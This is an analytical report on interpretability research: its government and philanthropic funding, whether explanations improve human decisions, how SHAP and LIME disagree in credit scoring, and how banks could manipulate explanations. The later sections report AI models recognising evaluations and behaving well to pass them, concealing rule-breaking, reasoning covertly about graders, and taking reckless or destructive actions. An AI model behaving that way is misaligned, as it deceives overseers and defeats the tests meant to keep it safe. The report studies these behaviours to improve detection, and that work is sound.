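| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | NSF, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | Safety | $10.9m for 11 projects | Last deadline January 2024; archived | Not itemised |
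| Deep learning alignment grants | Open Philanthropy | Safety (private) | $16.6m | April 2022 | One group of recipients among several; money not itemised |
| Geiger's research group | Open Philanthropy | Safety (private) | $737,000 | Two years | All, including teaching and mentoring |

The four government programmes with totals add up to about $103 million, counting only the three listed years of XAI and converting pounds at the rate Transformer used in 2025. This sum is close to meaningless as an estimate of what governments spend on interpretability.

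The largest problem is that about $47 million of the $103 million comes from the Alignment Project and Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which fund interpretability alongside other work and don't give a separate figure for it. Of the eleven Alignment Project awards with public descriptions, one clearly qualified as interpretability. Even if those eleven were a random sample, which they were not, the 95% confidence interval would run from one to about 23 of the 60 projects, or about £0.5 million to £10 million at the average grant of £450,000.

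The headings also change between rounds. A team checking AI-generated science would have counted towards interpretability in AI Forge's first round but not under the second-round headings that GovSignals lists, even if its research had not changed. Interpretability's share of the challenges fell from a third to under a quarter, partly because the headings changed.

A keyword search for "interpretability" would miss NSF's grant for NDIF, the one in this group that pays most directly for studying the internals of large models. Neither NSF's announcement nor the project description in the award record uses the word. They refer to "deep inference", internal computations and systems that are inscrutable to humans. The same search would also return any safety proposal that mentioned interpretability in passing.

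Announcements can also overstate what governments have spent so far. NSF first committed $1.6 million to NDIF and had raised the total to $6.2 million by August 2025, or 69% of what it had announced. That is reasonable progress for a four-year project in its second year, but an estimate based on the announcement would be nearly $3 million higher than one based on the award record. AISI normally pays its grants monthly in arrears, after teams report on their milestones, and can stop paying for a project that cannot be finished, so its £27 million is the amount it has promised rather than the amount it has paid.

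Companies and philanthropies supply some of the money in these government programs. OpenAI gave about a fifth of the Alignment Project's total. Open Philanthropy recommended $5 million for NSF to distribute through Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, and Good Ventures was also a partner. If all $5 million went to the 11 projects, private donors supplied nearly half of what NSF called its investment. Adding up British spending agency by agency could also count some money twice, because the Advanced Research and Invention Agency contributes to the Alignment Project.

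Grant lists understate spending because they leave out salaries. AISI has hired more than 100 technical staff, including its Model Transparency team, and their pay isn't in any list of grants. If five of them worked on interpretability and each cost £100,000 a year, which is a guess, they would cost £500,000 a year, more than the average Alignment Project grant. Compliance spending is even harder to trace. When the law leads a European bank to pay engineers to work out why its model rejected an applicant, that spending doesn't appear in any public research budget.

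Government funding can be compared only roughly with private funding. Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work in 2024. The Alignment Project's first round was about three times as large, although it covers projects lasting up to two years and includes private contributions. A full-sized AI Forge project would cost about four times as much per year as the grant to Geiger's group, excluding computing costs. Governments can therefore fund this research on at least the same scale as its main philanthropic funder. There is no reliable figure for company spending.

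Governments spend relatively little on interpretability. The British agency that backs the Alignment Project is spending £59 million on one programme of its own, Safeguarded AI, according to Transformer. That is more than twice the Alignment Project's total funding for its eleven research areas.

### Whether the label steers the research

One reading is that the research stays much the same and researchers describe it to suit whoever is paying. There is good evidence that this happens. David Bau appears under "Interpretability" in Good Ventures' list of alignment grants from 2022. Two years later Bau was leading NDIF, which NSF presented partly as an inquiry into cognition and partly as public-interest technology. Philanthropists worried about advanced AI and a civilian science agency both paid for research into the inner workings of neural networks.

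Some funders encourage rejected applicants to seek money for the same or similar work under another label. AISI told unsuccessful applicants to two of its earlier schemes, one of them about risks to society's wider systems, that they could submit the same projects to the Alignment Project. AI Forge lets unsuccessful teams return with revised ideas if these fit the new round's challenges. A team that proposed to make AI agents interpretable in the first round could now describe much the same plan as predicting emerging failures. Funders also recruit from overlapping groups of researchers. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a call for university partners, appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work.

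Other evidence suggests that labels do steer research. DARPA's first explainability programme paid for psychologists and for experiments with thousands of users because its purpose was to help people at work. A programme on lie detection probably wouldn't spend its money that way. DARPA also hopes AI Forge will "steer the broader AI community" towards capabilities that matter for national security. Surya Ganguli, a Stanford scientist, appears under "Interpretability" on the same 2022 list as Bau. In 2026 the AI Security Institute funded Ganguli and Eva Silverstein to make the results of training more predictable, using a method that Silverstein had helped to develop. Ganguli was funded both times in the name of alignment, but for quite different work.

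Ganguli may have chosen topics to match the available funding, or may already have had several interests and offered each funder the one it would like. AISI funded only a small fraction of its applicants, so it could shift the field towards theory by picking theorists, even if every applicant proposed what they already wanted to do. Researchers can relabel their work while funders steer the field, so it is a mistake to treat these as alternative explanations.

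The label seems to affect the basic techniques least and the final test most. Governments fund probes, steering and causal experiments under nearly every label. Depending on the label, researchers may test these techniques on a model that conceals information, with an officer who has a decision to make, or on several networks to see whether a pattern is general. Much of the influence on the research also comes from rules that have little to do with a programme's purpose. A 12-month deadline would push a civilian programme towards low-risk projects too, and a ban on foreign project leaders would shrink the pool of talent under any label.

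Most of the evidence so far consists of plans and a handful of names. Complete award records would show more about what governments fund, and some already exist. NSF awards have public descriptions, and AISI has published a full list of its 60 winners. The AI Forge website is meant to include information about each project and its outcomes, but GovSignals still showed none in August 2026.

With those records, someone could delete every sentence about purpose from the descriptions of funded projects and ask experts to guess who paid for each one. If the experts did no better than chance, the label would mostly reflect how projects are described, not what research they involve. If they guessed well, the next step would be to find out which details identified the funder, such as the choice of models, the people in the experiments or the measure of success. This test would not show whether funders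 change what researchers work on or choose researchers who already do that work. That would require comparing the same researchers' papers before and after they changed funders.

The unsuccessful applicants would be the most informative group to study. The Alignment Project turned down 41 of its 101 shortlisted proposals, many of them presumably close in quality to the winners. If most of those 41 teams do the same project with money from elsewhere, AISI's choice mainly affected who paid. If they drop it, or if those who turn to AI Forge switch from studying deceptive models to studying supply officers, the label has changed the research. DARPA also has useful data. It asked universities to rank interpretability, control and robustness by interest and to explain their choices. The answers show what universities wanted to work on before the programme had funded anything, but DARPA has said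 it will not release them publicly.

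## Whether the methods do what each purpose requires

Each purpose assumes that interpretability can do something specific. An explanation that deserves users' trust should help them decide when to follow a machine and when to overrule it. A bank that must explain a refusal needs a way to find the reasons for it, and someone else needs a way to check those reasons. Safety institutes and defence agencies expect a model's internals to reveal dangers that ordinary tests miss.

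### Do explanations improve decisions?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI did a task separately and together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself (g = −0.23). Whether the AI explained its advice made no significant difference to either result.

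Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. In one experiment, people judged hotel reviews as real or fake with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. On photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, a bank might improve oversight more by hiring experienced loan officers than by buying an explanation tool.

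The same team has since automated the review, using AI agents to find and read new studies. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier set. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, however, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). The researchers call this analysis exploratory. They did not correct for multiple comparisons, and experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways.

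Even if explanations caused the larger gains, people may not have understood the advice any better. When an AI is more accurate than its users, anything that makes them follow it more often, including a confident tone, will raise their scores. To distinguish better understanding from following the advice more often, researchers have to look at correct and incorrect advice separately.

In a November 2026 experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants got either one overall recommendation or a separate one for each type of data, with or without a plain-language explanation. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants accepted from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, participants overruled it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

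Suppose these rates held for a lending model that judges 90 of every 100 applications correctly. Explanations would lead loan officers to accept about four more of the 90 correct recommendations, but the officers would still catch only about four of the ten mistakes. The bank's average accuracy would improve, and so would its report to the regulator, but the officers would be no better at noticing when the model is wrong, which is the job the law gives them. This conflicts with DARPA's finding that explanations help more when the AI is wrong.

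Other recent studies are not much more encouraging. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions, then saw the AI's answer and then its explanation. Their accuracy was 49.8% after the answer and 48.8% after the explanation, while their confidence rose. They would have done far better by copying the AI, which the researchers had told them was right about 76% of the time. The study seems to have had only about 27 participants, judging by its test statistics. People who were more confident at the start were less likely to switch to a conflicting AI answer, and no explanation written afterwards can change that.

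Language models can also write explanations designed to persuade. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that 24 of the 80 people who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among people who also saw neutral explanations and lower among those who saw persuasive ones. A company that chose its explanations by how many users accepted them could therefore get worse decisions.

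Novices may be particularly vulnerable to AI errors. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, they followed the AI more readily, which made them more accurate overall but led them to rely on it too much when it was wrong.

Most of these experiments differ greatly from work in a real bank or command post. In the 2026 meta-analysis, crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, benefited less from AI than other participants did. Trained staff might therefore do better, but this should be tested in experiments with trained staff.

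A convincing test of this purpose would study trained users doing their real work and, as in DARPA's studies, would compare the same AI with and without explanations. A third group would get fluent but made-up explanations. Real explanations serve the purpose if the people who get them reject more of the AI's mistakes than either of the other groups, without rejecting more of its good advice. The made-up explanations act as a placebo, so if they work as well as the real ones, the content of the real explanations isn't helping users.

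### How two methods can rank the same inputs differently

An explanation that does not help a loan officer can still give a refused applicant what the law requires, provided that it states the real reasons for the refusal. Lenders usually look for those reasons with post-hoc methods, of which SHAP and LIME are especially common. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which compares an applicant with a reference group and divides the difference in score among the inputs. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs them through the model, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original.

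Take an applicant who spends 45% of their income on debt and has been in the same job for six years. Suppose the bank's model gives penalty points and refuses anyone with more than 32:

- 3 points for each percentage point of income above 30% that goes on debt, up to a maximum of 30 points
- 2 points for each year short of ten in the current job

The applicant gets the maximum of 30 points for debt and 8 for time in the job. The total is 38, so the bank refuses the loan.

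For SHAP, suppose that the bank uses a typical borrower as the reference, with 25% of income going on debt and seven years in the job. That borrower has 6 points. SHAP changes the borrower's details to the applicant's one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effects. With two inputs there are only two orders:

debt's share = ½ × (36 − 6) + ½ × (38 − 8) = 30

The same calculation gives time in the job a share of 2. The two shares add up to 32, the whole gap between the applicant and the typical borrower, and debt accounts for most of it.

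LIME might try debts between 43% and 47% of income and between five and seven years in the job. The debt penalty reaches its maximum at 40%, so changing debt within this range has no effect, while each extra year in the job removes 2 points. LIME therefore ranks time in the job first and gives debt no weight.

SHAP can also explain the same decision differently depending on whom the bank compares the applicant with. If the bank uses a typical refused applicant, who spends 42% of income on debt and has eight years in the job, the share SHAP assigns to debt falls to zero.

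| Method | Comparison | Debt | Time in the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Typical borrower | 30 points | 2 points |
| SHAP | Typical refused applicant | 0 points | 4 points |
| LIME | Slightly altered copies of the application | 0 points per percentage point | 2 points per year |

These results are all correct, but they show different things: why the applicant did worse than most borrowers, why they did worse than other people the bank refused, and what would happen if their details changed slightly. Counterfactual explanations have the same problem, since the model would approve the applicant either if their debt fell to 38% of income or if they stayed in the job for three more years.

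Real credit data show similar disagreements. For *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) trained a model on 32,581 loan applications and explained it with SHAP and LIME. The two methods agreed on eight of the ten most important inputs but on only one of the top three. LIME ranked home ownership first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists said they had run into such conflicts in their daily work.

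Pratama and Tseng also gave the combined results to a small language model and had it write an explanation. One applicant wanted to borrow $92,000, a full year's income, and the scoring model put the chance of default at 94%. The size of the loan was by far the largest factor, but the explanation omitted it and attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and business plans, all of which had lowered the estimate. This is a single case and the language model was tiny by current standards, so it is weak evidence of how often such mistakes happen. The researchers recommend checking each explanation against the numbers behind it, which a computer can do.

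### When the explainer has something to hide

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative situations, in which everyone wants the explanation to be informative, from adversarial ones, in which the person explaining has an interest in the outcome. It starts from the difference between an engineer, who can try several conflicting explanations and learn from how they differ, and a loan applicant, who gets only the one that the bank chooses to send. A bank that refuses a loan knows that the applicant might use the explanation against it in court, so it has a reason to prefer one that nobody can contest.

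Bordt and colleagues argue that such a bank does not need to lie, because it can choose the explanation method, its settings, the reference data, and even the model. They found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each applicant in a German credit dataset. In a test on diabetes data, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each model. If the second input in the example above were the applicant's home address instead of time in the job, the bank could truthfully report that address accounted for only 2 of the 32 points.

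Their second argument is that a regulator can't tell whether an explanation matches a model without being able to run the model on cases of its choice. With that access, they argue, the regulator can test directly for discrimination, so it doesn't need the bank's explanation.

The second argument is strong when the concern is discrimination but weaker for the applicant's other needs. If a bank has recorded an applicant's debts incorrectly, only the applicant is likely to notice, and only if the bank mentions debt. Regulators don't test every file, so their testing can't replace a notice that lets applicants spot errors in their own files.

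*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) replies directly to Bordt and colleagues with a cryptographic system designed to limit the bank's freedom to manipulate explanations. The bank first commits to one model, in a form that keeps the model secret but makes later changes detectable. With each explanation, it then sends a proof that it ran LIME correctly on that model. In tests on neural networks with standard LIME, producing a proof took up to a minute and a half, and checking one took about a tenth of a second. The system would stop a bank from using one model to make decisions and a more presentable one to explain them, but the bank could still choose an explanation method or settings that suit it before it commits.

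Others look for signs of manipulation in the explanations themselves. In one known attack, a model discriminates against real applicants but not against the artificial ones that LIME and SHAP create, so both methods miss the discrimination. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) presents a measure, AXE, that consistently scored the true explanation above the manipulated ones when the researchers repeated this attack. This helps against a known attack, but the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a proof that companies can still make an unfair model look fair if auditors rely on post-hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model.

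Theoretical work since 2022 has mostly supported Bordt and colleagues, some of whom contributed to it. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) shows that an auditor who sees only individual decisions and their explanations can't verify the explanations when a model has many inputs. Each explanation applies only to very similar applicants, so the auditor has too few other cases to check it against.

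In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows the possible models to a less complex set than the decision alone does. They prove that several popular methods fail this test for complex models. The penalty example gives a rough idea of why. LIME correctly reports that debt has no effect when it is around 45% of income, but without knowing how abruptly the model can change, nobody could infer what happens at 39%. Günther and colleagues doubt that current methods would satisfy the EU's right to an explanation.

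They also suggest two repairs. The bank could disclose and guarantee a limit on the model's complexity, such as how fast its score can change, or guarantee that the explanation holds for a range of similar applicants. In the example, the bank might state that debt makes no difference anywhere between 40% and 50% of income. This tells the applicant much more than a ranking does, and an auditor can test it.

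A bank could avoid much of the problem by using a model that people can read, but that model may be less accurate. In Pratama and Tseng's test on 6,517 applications, an ordinary logistic regression wrongly flagged 570 good borrowers as likely to default, while their complex model wrongly flagged 40 and caught more of the real defaults. Logistic regression is one of the simplest readable models, so more carefully designed ones might close some of that gap.

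Some disagreement between methods may also matter less than it appears. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) replaced people's exact ages with age bands before running a fixed model. SHAP's numbers changed, but its ranking of inputs hardly did, and the top three typically stayed the same. A lender that has to list the main reasons for a refusal needs a stable ranking more than exact numbers.

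Measures of faithfulness also disagree. Suppose a model refuses anyone with heavy debts or a recent default, and an applicant has both. An explanation that mentions only the debts passes one common measure, because the debts alone would lead to a refusal. It fails another, because the model would still refuse the applicant without the debts. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that the setting can justify some choices between measures. An applicant who wants to know what to change before reapplying needs to hear about both the debts and the default, so the second measure seems better here.

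For compliance, the regulator should choose the explanation method, the reference group and the measure of faithfulness, and the bank should commit to its model in advance. The regulator would draw a random sample of refused applicants, make the change that each explanation recommends, and check whether the model approves the loan. It would then change inputs that the explanation left out, such as the home address, to see whether any of them also reverses the decision. The bank would pass if the recommended changes nearly always worked and its explanations rarely left out an input that could also reverse the decision. The test does not require examining a network's internals, and existing methods could pass it for fairly simple models.

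### What safety researchers could do by late 2026

Mechanistic interpretability has changed the result of at least one pre-release assessment. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found a rate of 0%. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with recognising a test, and when they repeated the assessment with that pattern subtracted as the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%.

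This is close to what AISI hopes interpretability can do, since the behavioural tests alone had given false reassurance. But the 8% is hard to interpret. The true rate could be higher, because the researchers had only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, or lower, because interfering with the network might have caused some of the bad behaviour. The result shows that the original tests were unreliable, but it doesn't show how the model behaves with real customers.

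Anthropic has since made internal evidence a regular part of its assessments. Its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, included an alignment assessment. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of that assessment, reports that researchers regularly found internal signs of rule-breaking and concealment while the model was misbehaving, even when its written reasoning showed neither. The model also sometimes considered, without writing it down, how a grader would score its work. These findings support AISI's worry that reading a model's chain of thought will not be enough.

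Anthropic similarly reported in June 2026 that the later Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Such evidence helps to distinguish a model that misunderstands a rule from one that represents the rule and breaks it anyway, and a developer would try to correct these two faults differently.

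Most of these findings, however, came after researchers had seen a model do something wrong and looked inside it for the reason. It is much harder to show that a model is hiding something when it has behaved perfectly, as the detection team's failure in AISI's 2025 test suggests. Outsiders also can't repeat Anthropic's analyses without access to its models' internals.

### Ambitious and modest aims

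Sparse autoencoders are the best-known disappointment. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on them, hoping for a readable account of anything a model was doing. The team had predicted that probes built on an autoencoder's features would work better on unfamiliar data, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says this "by and large seems to have been false". The features also worked poorly for removing knowledge from a model. The team thinks it lost time by measuring how well an autoencoder reconstructed a model's activity without knowing how good the reconstruction had to be for any practical purpose.

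The team has since given up near-complete reverse engineering as its main goal. It now picks a problem that matters for safety, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest method first. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda (2025), who leads the team, cites the Claude Sonnet 4.5 case as support, noting that simple steering worked better there than more complex methods. Nanda told Wiblin on the *80,000 Hours* podcast that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead and that he saw no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

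Others still expect more, as the five-to-ten-year forecast cited by the Federation of American Scientists shows. Google DeepMind's team doesn't rule out the ambitious goals and doesn't want everyone to stop pursuing them. One researcher objected in a reply to the team's post that important discoveries rarely come from working backwards from a practical goal, and that Newton and Darwin, for example, could not have predicted the uses of their work.

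A 2026 essay, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, makes a more specific objection. Interpretability costs more than black-box testing, so if researchers judge both by the same practical results, only the interpretability projects that outperform black-box testing will survive, whether or not they produce any understanding. The essay also warns that tools for translating a model's internal activity into sentences can describe thoughts the model never had. Pratama and Tseng's loan explanation has the same fault, but here it would mislead a safety evaluator.

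The modest approach has the better record so far, since its main example changed a real assessment, while nobody has come close to reverse-engineering a frontier model. But evaluators can use it to answer only the questions they think to ask. The Anthropic team could suppress test awareness because it already suspected the model had it. Detecting an unfamiliar form of deception might require the broader understanding that the ambitious researchers want.

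The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers' shift to "defence-in-depth", in which they combine safeguards during training, at release and afterwards so that one failure does less damage. Governments commissioned this series of reports, and more than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). With this approach to safeguards, an imperfect probe can be useful if it doesn't fail in the same cases as the others, but it isn't enough on its own to show that a model is safe.

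To show that interpretability meets the safety purpose, researchers could repeat AISI's 2025 test with two groups of auditors. Auditors with access to the models' internals would have to identify the sabotaged models better than equally skilled auditors who can only talk to the models. With 20 models, each with a 50% chance of being sabotaged, an auditor who guesses would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time, so 15 correct answers would be good evidence that the method works at all. Relying on the method to clear models for release would require far more evidence. An audit would have to catch about 60 sabotaged models in a row to show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than one in 20. That result would apply only to similar kinds of sabotage.

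National security needs a different test, because the military also wants to foresee honest mistakes. One team of certifiers could use interpretability and an AI system's test record to predict which of 100 planned exercises the system will fail, and how, before anyone runs them. A second team would make the same predictions from the test record alone. If the first team's predictions were clearly better, that would show interpretability helps. AI Forge has no results yet, and Anthropic's assessments don't provide this evidence because they test for bad intentions rather than errors such as mistaking gallons for litres.

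### Whether success carries over

A bank that passes the compliance test has shown that its explanations are true, but its loan officers may be no better at their jobs. Knowing that the model would have approved the applicant at 38% does not tell an officer whether 45% is really too risky. To judge that, the officer needs information about borrowers that the model lacks.

Success with users is even less likely to carry over to other purposes. An explanation that helps operators most of the time may leave out the one input a court would care about. It may also be too simple to be accurate, like the approximate models that DARPA allowed.

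Safety research has more to offer regulators. If post-hoc explanations can make an unfair model look fair, inspecting its internals gives an auditor another way to find the unfairness. The probes and steering experiments that AISI wants could in principle do this for a neural network, as Tripathy and Buckmann tried to do for mortgages. But many lenders have little use for neural networks. Pratama and Tseng's random forest, which combines many decision trees, beat every neural network they tried on its own, and a random forest has no internal activity for a probe to read.

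The connection becomes closer if banks start using language models to judge applications. The compliance test resubmits altered applications, which a credit-scoring formula treats like any others. A language model might detect that two applications differ only in the address, infer that a regulator is testing it, and judge them more fairly than it would a real customer's application. The regulator would then have the same problem that Anthropic had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and might need to look inside the model to find out whether the test was valid.
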